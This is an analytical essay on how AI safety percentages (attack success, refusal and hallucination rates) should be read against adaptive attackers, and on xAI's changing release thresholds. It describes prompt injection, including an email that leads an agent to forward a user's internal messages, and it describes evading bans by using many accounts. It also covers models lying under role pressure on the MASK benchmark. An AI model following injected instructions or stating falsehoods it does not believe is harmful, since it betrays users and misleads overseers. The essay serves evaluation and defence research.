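# What a fixed percentage safety target means against an adaptive adversary

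## Safety rates, attack sets and attackers who adapt

Developers of large language models usually state safety as a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the share of attacks it withstands, or the share of its answers that are false. Testers calculate this figure by running a set of prompts through the model and counting the outcomes. The figure therefore describes only those prompts and that way of counting, and it may not hold against someone who studies the model's defences and looks for a gap.

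When the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5, for example, it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for the version that operates a web browser. How far this supports the claim that the model resists 99% of attacks depends on what Anthropic counted, who chose the attacks, how many tries each target got and who judged success. Anthropic answered most of this in the note to a chart. The attacks came from its own automated attacker, which tries and combines techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The percentage is a share of attacks, not of environments, so the attacker could have succeeded at least once in a good many environments. Anthropic did not state who or what decided that an attack had succeeded.

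### What the rates count

Five rates cover most of what developers publish.

| Rate | Definition | Example (all numbers invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests that the model declines | The model declines 940 of 1,000 harmful requests: 94% |
| False refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the model or its safeguards refuse or block | The model turns away 12 of 1,000 ordinary chemistry questions: 1.2% |
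| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacks that produce the forbidden result | 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed: 1% per attempt |
| ASR at k | Share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds | 50 requests get 20 attempts each, and 10 requests give way at least once: ASR at 20 is 20% |
| Hallucination rate | Share of answers (or of questions, if so stated) on which the model asserts something false as fact | The model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong: 10% of answers, 8% of questions |

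Developers do not always use these names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document reporting the models' tests and safeguards at release, gives a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts on which the reply did not help with the harm. This is close to a refusal rate, but it also counts replies that steer the user somewhere safer without a flat refusal, and it excludes replies that open with a refusal and then supply the dangerous detail. The card's "over-refusal rate" is the false refusal rate.

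A refusal rate or an attack success rate (ASR) means little without the false refusal rate. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that a defence that refuses everything reduces attack success to zero but is useless. Hallucination rates have the same weakness, since a model can avoid stating falsehoods by never answering. Anthropic notes in its system card that Mythos 5.1 abstains on factual questions less often than its predecessor, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

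The ASR of 1% and the ASR at 20 of 20% in the table can come from the same test. If a test makes 20 attempts at each of 50 requests, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 1%. The ASR at 20 is 20% if the ten successes fall on ten different requests, but only 2% if they all fall on one. A developer could truthfully announce 99% resistance in either case. ASR at k never falls as k grows, and how fast it rises depends on how the successes cluster.

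Studies differ in which of these denominators they use. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts every attempt, so a request that the testers try in several disguises counts several times. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* counts each harmful behaviour once, as broken or not broken within ten tries. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) uses ASR at 15 and counts "battles", each of which is one run of up to 15 rounds between an attacker and a defender.

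Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found no standard vocabulary for these choices, and found authors using the same term, such as "Top-1", for different quantities. Some authors count a request as broken if any of the prepared variants works on it. Others compute each variant's success rate over all requests and report the highest. Suppose three variants each break a different third of the requests. Counting any variant gives 100%, and reporting the best variant gives 33%. The lower number is more relevant to anyone worried about a universal jailbreak, which is one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests.

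### Prompts and judges

A rate can also mislead if the test includes harmless prompts. In a published list of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the AI companies' usage policies would forbid answering. Answering them still raises the measured attack success rate.

Then someone has to decide whether each attack worked. With thousands of replies to score, testers often give this job to another language model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this goes wrong. Many of these automated judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge. If a developer uses the same judge within the defence to filter the model's replies, the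 defence is guaranteed a perfect score.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect into a formula. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will on average be

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their illustration, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASR is 60% for the first system, where the judge mostly errs by counting failures as successes (TPR 90%, FPR 30%), and 46% for the second, where it mostly errs by missing successes (TPR 76%, FPR 16%). The problem is worse at the low rates that developers like to announce. In an invented case, the true rate is 1% and the judge catches every real success but also counts 1% of failures as successes. The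 measured rate is then 1.99%, and about half of the reported successes were failures.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and where a defence sits

Most attacks that testers count are either jailbreaks or prompt injections, which differ in who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes prompts that get the model to give help its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore classifies jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks".

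In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An agent is a model that can act for its user by opening web pages, sending mail or running code. OpenAI describes the result as the agent following the attacker's intent instead of the user's. In an example from Anthropic's system card, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and forwards the messages. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

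The two also differ in how easily a tester can score them. It is often a matter of opinion whether a reply to a jailbreak is harmful, but a program can check whether the agent sent the messages. Jain and colleagues score their scenarios with such checks, although they concede that a fixed rule also misreads some replies.

Developers defend against both kinds of attack in two main ways. The first is to train the model itself to resist them. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for recognising the injected instructions and declining to follow them. The second is to add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. For agents, the screening can also cover incoming documents and outgoing actions. Anthropic's coding agent has a detector on what the model reads and a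 classifier on what it tries to do, so an attack would have to get past both.

A published rate may describe the trained model alone or the model with its classifiers, and the two rates can differ greatly. Anthropic measured the harmless response rates in its 2026 card without the extra safeguards that customers get in production, but a reader could easily mistake them for the product's rates.

### Three levels of attacker

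The weakest attacker replays a list. Testers collect attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models, and fix the list before they run the defence. If they do not change it in response to the defence, it is a static attack set. Such a set takes little effort to use, and it gives every model the same inputs, which makes comparison easier. According to Jain and colleagues, most safety benchmarks work this way. But the attacks date from before the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the prompts in these lists worked against some earlier model when they were published, which is weak evidence about a new one. Anthropic cites their paper in its system card when it warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security.

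A stronger attacker tries many variants on each target without learning anything from the replies, and succeeds if any one of them works. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) models this clearly by giving the attacker up to 34 templates, prepared in advance, for each test item and counting only the best result. Repeating a single prompt can also work, because language models usually answer with some randomness. The same request sent fifty times may get forty-nine refusals and one answer.

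An adaptive attacker, the strongest kind, designs or revises attacks using knowledge of the defence or its responses. The attacker sends an attempt, reads the refusal, guesses what caused it, then changes the wording or the whole approach and tries again. The attacker can be a person, a search program or another language model. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, it is a language model that sees its last six attempts and the beginning of each reply.

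How much an adaptive attacker can learn depends on access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three settings. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each change to a prompt shifts the output. With black-box access, the attacker may still receive the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and can use them to tell whether an attempt came close. In the most restricted setting, the attacker sees only the finished text, as an ordinary customer does, but can still use it to adapt.

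Authors use the word "adaptive" loosely, so it helps to check what the attacker saw. In *False Floors* (2026), the "adaptive" attacker picks one template in advance for a whole pool of models, and the "targeted" attacker picks one for each model. Neither rewrites anything after the model replies. Anthropic also called its browser attacker adaptive and described it as trying and combining known techniques. It is unclear from that description whether the attacker reads the model's answers.

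Making many attempts and learning from them are separate advantages for an attacker. Most tests that let an attacker adapt also allow many attempts, which makes it hard to tell which advantage made the attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues separated the two by giving two attackers the same scenarios and the same cap of 15 attempts. Only one attacker kept a record of its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, so any difference in their results beyond chance comes from that record.

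The distinction also matters to the defender, because each kind of attacker calls for a different remedy. Limiting attempts, or banning users after repeated violations, mainly hinders an attacker who relies on many tries. Anthropic notes that although its own tests allow many attempts per scenario, each further attempt outside the laboratory raises the chance of detection. An attacker who learns quickly from a few replies is hindered less by such limits than by a system that reveals little about why it blocked something.

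### Reliability targets and security targets

The same percentage can be a good result for a reliability target, which concerns failures that arise from ordinary use, but a poor one for a security target, where someone is looking for failures.

Suppose that a model gets one historical date in 1,000 wrong (again an invented number). Over a million such questions, its users will get about 1,000 wrong dates, spread among them more or less at random. Halving the rate halves the damage. Now suppose that one attack prompt in 1,000 works against the model. Whoever finds that prompt will use it repeatedly instead of the other 999, and may share it. Anthropic observes that an attacker can also send one successful prompt injection email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

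The two targets therefore need different samples. For reliability, the prompts should resemble what users type. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a developer could learn how often the system misbehaves in the real world from a rate over harmful prompts in actual user traffic, but not from a rate over an improvised list. For security, the prompts need not resemble ordinary traffic. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence should be measured against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows its design and whose computing budget the testers have not artificially restricted. A hallucination rate is normally a reliability figure, since nobody is trying to make the model err. A refusal rate can be either. If the harmful requests are undisguised, it is a reliability figure, though people sometimes read it as a security figure.

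People disagree about how high a security target has to be. The software developer Simon Willison argues that a fix that works 99% of the time is not good enough. He draws a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it completely by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, and if they make a mistake, they can fix it and be fully protected again. Willison argues that if the available protection were only 99% effective, no online service built on such a database would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he also criticizes products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

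The comparison with SQL injection sets a fair standard but is less helpful about how to meet it. Developers prevent SQL injection by keeping data and commands separate, and NIST identifies the lack of that separation as the flaw in language models. Rando and colleagues, though pessimistic, record the opposing view that several imperfect layers together might be secure enough. OpenAI's stated aim for its browser agent is similarly to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defences are secure only because breaking them takes too much computation, but they would not count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day. Judging defences this way requires measuring the effort an attack takes, in attempts, hours or money. An attack success rate does not measure that effort, so developers also need to report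 how much the attackers put in.

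## The mathematics of a fixed rate under repeated attack

The simplest measure of an attacker's effort is the number of attempts. Elementary probability shows how well the result of one attempt predicts the result of many, and what assumptions the prediction requires.

### The average attack and the best attack

Since a model's answers are partly random, let p(x) be the probability that attack x produces the forbidden result. When testers draw attacks from a collection D, the ASR per attempt estimates

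average risk = mean of p(x) over the attacks x in D.

An attacker who can choose what to send cares about a different quantity:

worst-case risk = maximum of p(x) over all inputs x in X.

Here X is everything the attacker can send, which includes the attacks in D and, for a text model, a practically unlimited number of other prompts. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so apart from sampling error the measured rate is a lower bound on the worst case, but it gives no upper bound.

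The average also depends on who assembled D. *Your AI agent can be compromised*, by the security firm Gray Swan, reports that 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in one of the firm's public attack competitions. On a benchmark of attacks that the firm had selected for their strength, the rate was 4.7%. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because an attack in the competition counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user. An attack success rate is defined only for a stated collection of attacks, so neither figure is the model's "true" rate.

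Game theorists would describe the situation as a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, commits to a move. The other player, the follower, sees that move and picks the best reply to it. A developer who releases a model is the leader, and the attacker is the follower. If p(x, d) is the probability that attack x works against defence d, a developer who expects a well-chosen reply should look for

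minimum over d of [maximum over x of p(x, d)].

In words, the developer should pick the defence with the lowest success rate for its most effective attack, among those that still answer harmless requests. A developer who tunes a defence against a static attack set minimises the average of p(x, d) over D instead, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose the set contains 1,000 attacks. Defence A always stops 999 of them and never stops the last one, while defence B stops each attack 99% of the time. The measured ASR is 0.1% for A and 1% for B, so a developer minimising the average would choose A. But an attacker who finds the one attack that A never stops will succeed on every try, whereas each attack in the set succeeds against B on only 1% of tries.

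Real attackers do not know p(x, d) at first. They have to search for the gap, and the search may stop well short of the maximum. The developer can also patch a gap once someone reports it, which amounts to a new first move. So an attacker with a limited number of attempts usually gets a result between the average and the maximum.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose every attempt on a target succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

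1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. While this chance is small, it is close to k × p, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. Under these assumptions, a patient attacker eventually breaks any target for which p is above zero. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, draws this conclusion from the model's 4.7% rate, reasoning that nothing limits the number of attempts and one will eventually work.

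Anthropic published enough data to test this. Its launch announcement for Opus 4.5 charted attack success "at k queries". Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the values as 4.7% at one query, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures.

The chart's label doesn't specify what the percentages are shares of. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card, they come from a test in which Gray Swan ran its Agent Red Teaming benchmark and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which introduced the benchmark, counts success per target behaviour, such as leaking a particular kind of private record. Anthropic's card for the next model, Opus 4.6, defines the rate as the probability that an attacker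 finds a successful attack within k attempts, evaluated over scenarios. The figures are therefore ASR at k, and 63.0% is a share of targets, not attempts.

Press reports described all three figures as prompt injection, but they probably cover more than that. Anthropic presented the benchmark in two versions, one with only indirect prompt injection and one that added direct attacks and jailbreaks. In the later card, Anthropic corrected some grading errors and reported 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts on indirect injection alone. The corrections alone are unlikely to explain a drop from 63.0% to 16.5%, so the launch chart most likely shows the combined version.

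The table compares the reported rates with two calculations. One uses the formula above with p = 4.7% for every target. The other assumes that 63% of targets have about a 7.5% chance of breaking on each attempt and that the other 37% never break, which gives 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^k).

| Attempts per target | Reported | Same 4.7% for every target | 63% of targets at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
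| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The uniform calculation is only a few percentage points too high at ten attempts, but it is badly wrong at 100. It predicts that fewer than 1% of targets would survive 100 attempts, when 37% did.

The two-group calculation illustrates uneven vulnerability but does not prove it. It fits all three points, but I chose its two numbers to match the rates at 1 and 100 attempts, so only the rate at 10 is a check. The published benchmark has 44 behaviours, and with that many targets the standard error on a rate of 63% is about seven points, so quite different curves would also fit.

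The plateau could also come from the attack list rather than the model. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute built the benchmark from competition entries, keeping up to five strong attacks for each combination of behaviour and model. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), this left 4,700 attacks for the 44 behaviours, or about 107 each. If the Opus 4.5 test used a list of similar length, 100 attempts would nearly exhaust it, and "never break" would mean only that nothing on the list worked.

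A browser test in the Opus 4.6 card gives a second check, with per-attempt and per-scenario rates in the same table. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in 6.40% of attempts and, with ten attempts per scenario, at least once in 18.77% of scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded in about 48% of them.

The error goes in the same direction both times because (1 − p)^k, the chance that a target withstands k attempts, is a convex function of p, so the expected share broken is always lower for unequal targets than for equal ones with the same mean. For example, suppose two targets each break 10% of the time, while in a second pair one breaks 20% of the time and the other never does. Both pairs average 10%, but after ten attempts the expected share broken is 65% for the equal pair and 45% for the unequal pair, because extra attempts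 on the immune target achieve nothing. The simple formula is therefore an upper bound on the expected ASR at k for an attacker who keeps drawing independently from the same attacks.

An adaptive attacker can exceed this figure because their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. Someone might spend ten attempts working out what a safeguard classifier reacts to and succeed on the eleventh. Differences between targets also help an attacker who does not mind which one falls. In the two-group calculation, this attacker needs only about nine attempts for an even chance of success against a breakable target, and can leave the harder ones alone.

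### What zero successes allow

Some tests end without a single successful attack. That does not show that p is zero, but it does make large values of p implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% probability:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no successes in 129 trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate p is 2.3%. With none in 200, it is 1.5%. Some papers use a stricter convention, which allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. This is probably why *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, reports a bound of 3.6% for its results with no successes, since the stricter convention gives that value for 100 trials. Under the 5% convention, testers need about 3,000 trials with no successes to support a claim that p is below 0.1%, and about three million to support a claim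 that it is below one in a million.

The 129 comes from a browser test of Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero, which holds only with the product's Auto Mode safeguards switched on. Each trial here is a scenario, so the result is compatible with the same procedure breaking up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. It is hard to say which scenarios count as similar, because the 129 environments are not a random sample. Anthropic chose them so that the model would always see the attack, which also makes the test harder. The environments may also resemble one another. If they fell into 13 families, and the attack worked on either every member of a family or none, there would really be only 13 trials, and the bound would be 21%.

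A target that has survived 200 independent attempts could still have a 1.5% chance of breaking on each attempt. At that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic reported a 0% attack success rate for Opus 4.6 in a coding test with 200 attempts per goal, but the attacker was adaptive, so its attempts were not independent and this calculation does not strictly apply.

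An upper bound measured against one set of attacks can fail when the attacks change. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in a computer-use test that allowed 200 attempts per target. The rates that Anthropic reported at 200 attempts in that test are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14 targets, and zero failures out of 14 gives an upper bound of 19%. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version of the test from Gray Swan, and the same model failed on 78.6% of targets. Sampling error is a poor explanation for a gap that large, and the first result applied only to the weaker attacks.

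### Forecasting many attempts from few

Running thousands of attempts on every target is expensive, so several groups have tried to forecast the result from a smaller test.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attacker who sends random variations of a harmful request until one works. The attacker sees only the model's replies and learns nothing from them. The test used 159 requests, and the authors checked apparent successes by hand. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a current model at the time, one plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time, while 10,000 variations broke 78% of the requests. The authors found that the curve between such points roughly followed a power law:

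−log(ASR at N) = a × N^(−b).

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the left-hand side, so an ASR of 25% at 1,000 attempts would become 50% at 10,000 and 71% at 100,000. Forecasts from a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts missed the measured ASR at 10,000 attempts, or 7,200 for images and audio, by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high, and so understated the risk for those models.

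Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the unevenness between targets. They assume that each request has its own fixed success probability and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, here called s and t. Averaging the repeated-attempt formula over this distribution gives

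ASR at N = 1 − B(s, t + N) / B(s, t),

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. For large N, the share of surviving requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−s). The version of the method that worked best measures the ASR after n attempts and scales the survivors down:

ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^s.

Suppose that 80% of requests have fallen after 100 attempts and that s is 0.5. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.316, or about 94%. With s at 0.2 it is 87%, because a small s means many requests with a success probability close to zero. (The authors at one point describe a small s as a sign of rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

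They tested the method on the same 159 requests, with three automated attackers, two models and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. The largest error was about six points, where the forecast was 83% and the measured rate was 89%. For comparison, they also estimated each request's success probability separately and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gave an average error of 12.04 points. That approach underestimates the ASR because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. The repeated-attempt formula therefore overstates the risk when applied to the average rate, and understates it when applied to noisy estimates for each target.

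Other researchers doubt that one smooth distribution describes the targets. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, many targets never broke in 100 attempts, while others broke nearly every time. A Beta distribution cannot assign positive probability to exactly zero, so the study added a separate share of targets with p = 0. Even this extended model fitted badly, which the study attributes to the assumed mixture. The Opus 4.5 figures are too coarse to show whether a single Beta distribution is adequate. One that matches them at 1 and 100 attempts gives 27.5% at 10, against a reported 33.6%, but with a few dozen targets the difference could be due to chance.

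*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law in the number of attempts, N. It attributes the faster, exponential growth reported at large N to the limited size of the datasets. This could happen because any list of 159 requests has a hardest one, and once the attack has succeeded on all but a few, the success probabilities of those few determine the curve. A power law fitted to the early part can then fail at larger N, even if the attacker never changes method.

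Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, come closer to the worst case by forecasting the highest probability of a given harmful output across a large set of queries. They first estimate this probability for each query in a much smaller test set. Extreme value theory, which is used to study floods and other rare events, suggests that the highest values in such a set often follow a regular pattern. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate the score of the one-in-10,000 or one-in-90,000 query.

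The misuse tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with another model writing up to 100,000 queries for each. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum, compared with 72% across all test sizes. About a third of the forecasts were too low, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one specified harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than judging full answers but is less realistic. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the largest probability would exceed 50%.

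A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for spotting a problem before release, but that is a wide margin for a safety target. If the forecast success rate for the most effective query is 0.1%, the true rate could be as low as 0.01% or as high as 1%. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts with that query succeeds is about 1% at the low end and 63% at the high end.

None of these methods covers a new kind of attack, because each assumes that future attempts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to non-adaptive adversaries and say that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, model and judge. In their tests against GPT-4.1-mini, with the same requests and the same judge, the three attackers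 reached success rates of 75%, 93% and almost 100% at 1,000 attempts. A perfect forecast for the weakest attacker would therefore have missed the strongest by almost 25 points. The order of the attackers can also change with the number of attempts. The one that reached 93% started behind the one that reached 75% and overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

More data from the old attacks cannot fix this, because an attack that has no chance of appearing in the test could succeed anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time without changing the test's expected result.

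### When a fixed rate does limit an attacker

Some security systems rely on a fixed rate. If a bank card has a randomly assigned four-digit PIN and locks after three wrong guesses, a thief has a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the PIN. A thief who knows exactly how the system works and adapts after each guess still can't improve these odds, because a wrong guess rules out only one of the 10,000 possibilities. In the Stackelberg game, the bank moves first but keeps a random part of its move secret. The average and the worst case are then the same, since no first guess is better than any other.

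The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most k × p, where p is the highest success probability that any attempt can have. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, but the system has to enforce the limit on k, and p has to be a true maximum. If customers pick their own PINs, p is no longer 1 in 10,000. If a hypothetical 5% of them chose one of the three most popular PINs, a thief who tried those three would succeed 5% of the time.

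The same weakness is clearer in biometric checks. Suppose a phone's fingerprint reader accepts a stranger's finger once in 50,000 tries and requires a passcode after five failures. A random stranger then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in. But the manufacturer measured that rate on strangers using their own fingers, so it does not apply to an attacker who has copied the owner's fingerprint. That attacker still gets only five tries, but one may be enough.

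A company that offers a language model can also cap attempts, with rate limits or bans. It can enforce k, at least for each account, but it knows only an average for p. A card's guess counter is tied to the card the thief wants to use, so opening another bank account provides no more guesses. But a rate limit or ban applies to the attacker's account, and the attacker can reach the same model through another one.

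Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1% and the company bans an account after ten attempts. An attacker with one account has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. With a hundred accounts, the attacker gets 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance. Those accounts cost $100 in total if each costs a dollar, or $10,000 if each requires a verified identity that costs $100 to fake. How much protection the ban provides therefore depends on how much the attacker is willing to spend.

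Detection that works only some of the time leads to a similar result. If each failed attempt has a probability q of triggering a ban, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + q − p × q).

With p at 0.1% and q at 5%, this is about 2% per account, and 50 accounts again raise it to 63%. The calculation favours the defender by assuming that the attacker learns nothing from one account that would help on the next. An attacker may also be able to practise on a different model, where the company cannot see the failures.

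In prompt injection, the attacker may not need an account. Each time an agent reads a poisoned web page, the attacker gets another attempt through an innocent user's account, so banning that user would be pointless. The company can block the page or look for the same instructions elsewhere, but it cannot cap the number of attempts by limiting each user's requests.

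## Policy documents: how developers choose their thresholds

Developers can use probability to work out what a given success rate implies, but not to decide how low the rate should be. They address that question in safety frameworks, which are public documents that describe the severe risks they test for and the conditions, called risk acceptance criteria, that a model must meet before release. Most frameworks state these criteria in words rather than numbers. The clearest exception was xAI, the developer of the Grok models. For about ten months, it published two percentages that its models had to stay below.

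### xAI's thresholds from draft to removal

The thresholds in xAI's February 2025 draft framework were mostly placeholders. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)". A low score is safer on this test because a model that knows less virology is less useful to someone building a weapon. Next to the placeholder, xAI listed scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language models of the time. It used similar placeholders for five other capability benchmarks, each with a suggested ceiling below the score of human experts or an existing model. The gap ranged from 5 points on a hacking benchmark to 29 on a test of laboratory protocols, and xAI did not explain either gap.

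The draft also stated that safeguards are adequate only if the model's benchmark results stay within the thresholds. That suggests xAI meant to test the model with its safeguards on. If so, a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer. Two months later, in the change log to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI called re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and replaced it with separate tests of each safeguard. The approach is flawed because a model that refuses a plain exam question may still answer a disguised one.

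On August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) published the finished *Risk Management Framework*. The capability ceilings had gone, and two criteria for releasing a model took their place:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- The model must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty under pressure.

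xAI dropped the draft's sentence about safeguards being adequate only within the thresholds. It kept another passage, which allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. So even in their firmest form the two percentages came with an exception, and xAI did not state who would decide when it applied or on what evidence.

In the December 30, 2025 version, xAI (2025) renamed the document *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and declared that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. xAI left the wording of both criteria unchanged and repeated its promise to add thresholds for other benchmarks, although it had added none since August.

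The version that took effect on June 30, 2026 contains neither number and no mention of MASK, and it does not explain why the old criteria were removed. Under this version, xAI releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin (xAI, 2026). It supplements benchmark results with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to break the safeguards (red-teaming), and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

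Two consecutive sentences in xAI's new wording, about residual risk (the risk that remains once safeguards are in place), also appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. In one, the developer promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". xAI's document has no section defining these tiers, which OpenAI's sets out in detail. xAI may define them in a fuller document for regulators, but readers of the public version cannot tell what level of risk would stop a release.

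xAI has not stopped using MASK. In the change log of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 17, it lists corrected MASK results among its updates. The company still measures dishonesty, but its framework no longer names a rate that would be too high.

### The meaning of 1 in 20

xAI gave no reason for choosing 1 in 20. It did explain how it chose the subject matter of its biology and chemistry safeguards. With SecureBio, NIST, the research organisation RAND and the engineering biology consortium EBRC, it identified critical steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon, such as obtaining restricted materials, and it restricts help with those steps. This reasoning supports a choice of questions to refuse. It does not show why answering 4% of them would be acceptable and answering 6% would not.

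Critics objected that the rule doesn't specify whether the restricted queries include jailbreaks. If they are all plain questions, 1 in 20 is only a reliability target. Including a fixed list of jailbreaks would make the rule stricter, but it still wouldn't limit what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

The rule is also loose in ways unrelated to jailbreaks. If a model answered just under 5% of restricted queries at random, someone who asked 14 of them would have an even chance of getting at least one answer. xAI did not publish the number of queries or say whether it accounts for sampling error. A model that answered four of 100 restricted queries would pass, although its true rate on similar queries could be as high as 8.9% (the 95% upper bound). The query set also includes benign queries, but xAI set no limit on how many of these a model may refuse, so a model that refused everything would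 pass.

### MASK and the release of Grok Code Fast 1

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states when asked neutrally. In an invented example, the tester instructs the model to act as a health spa's sales assistant, and a customer asks whether the spa's mineral water cures diabetes. The tester also asks the model, without the role, whether mineral water cures diabetes. If the model's neutral answers are consistently "no" but it tells the customer "yes", the "yes" counts as dishonest.

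xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) defines the rate as the share of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. "Belief" here means only that the model's neutral answers agree with one another. The remaining share includes evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no settled belief, as well as honest answers. A model that lied on 45 questions out of 100, evaded 40 and told the truth on 15 would therefore pass a threshold of 1 in 2.

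xAI gave no reason for this threshold either. The draft had suggested "<50%" as an example, and the finished framework turned the example into the rule. The framework uses MASK as evidence about loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The connection is not obvious. The model in the spa example is doing what its instructions demand, which is some way from resisting human control. On the other hand, people who supervise an AI system rely partly on its own account of what it has done, so a readiness to state falsehoods is at least relevant. Even then, it is hard to see why 49% would be reassuring. xAI itself warned in the framework that a model which recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a low score would not settle the matter.

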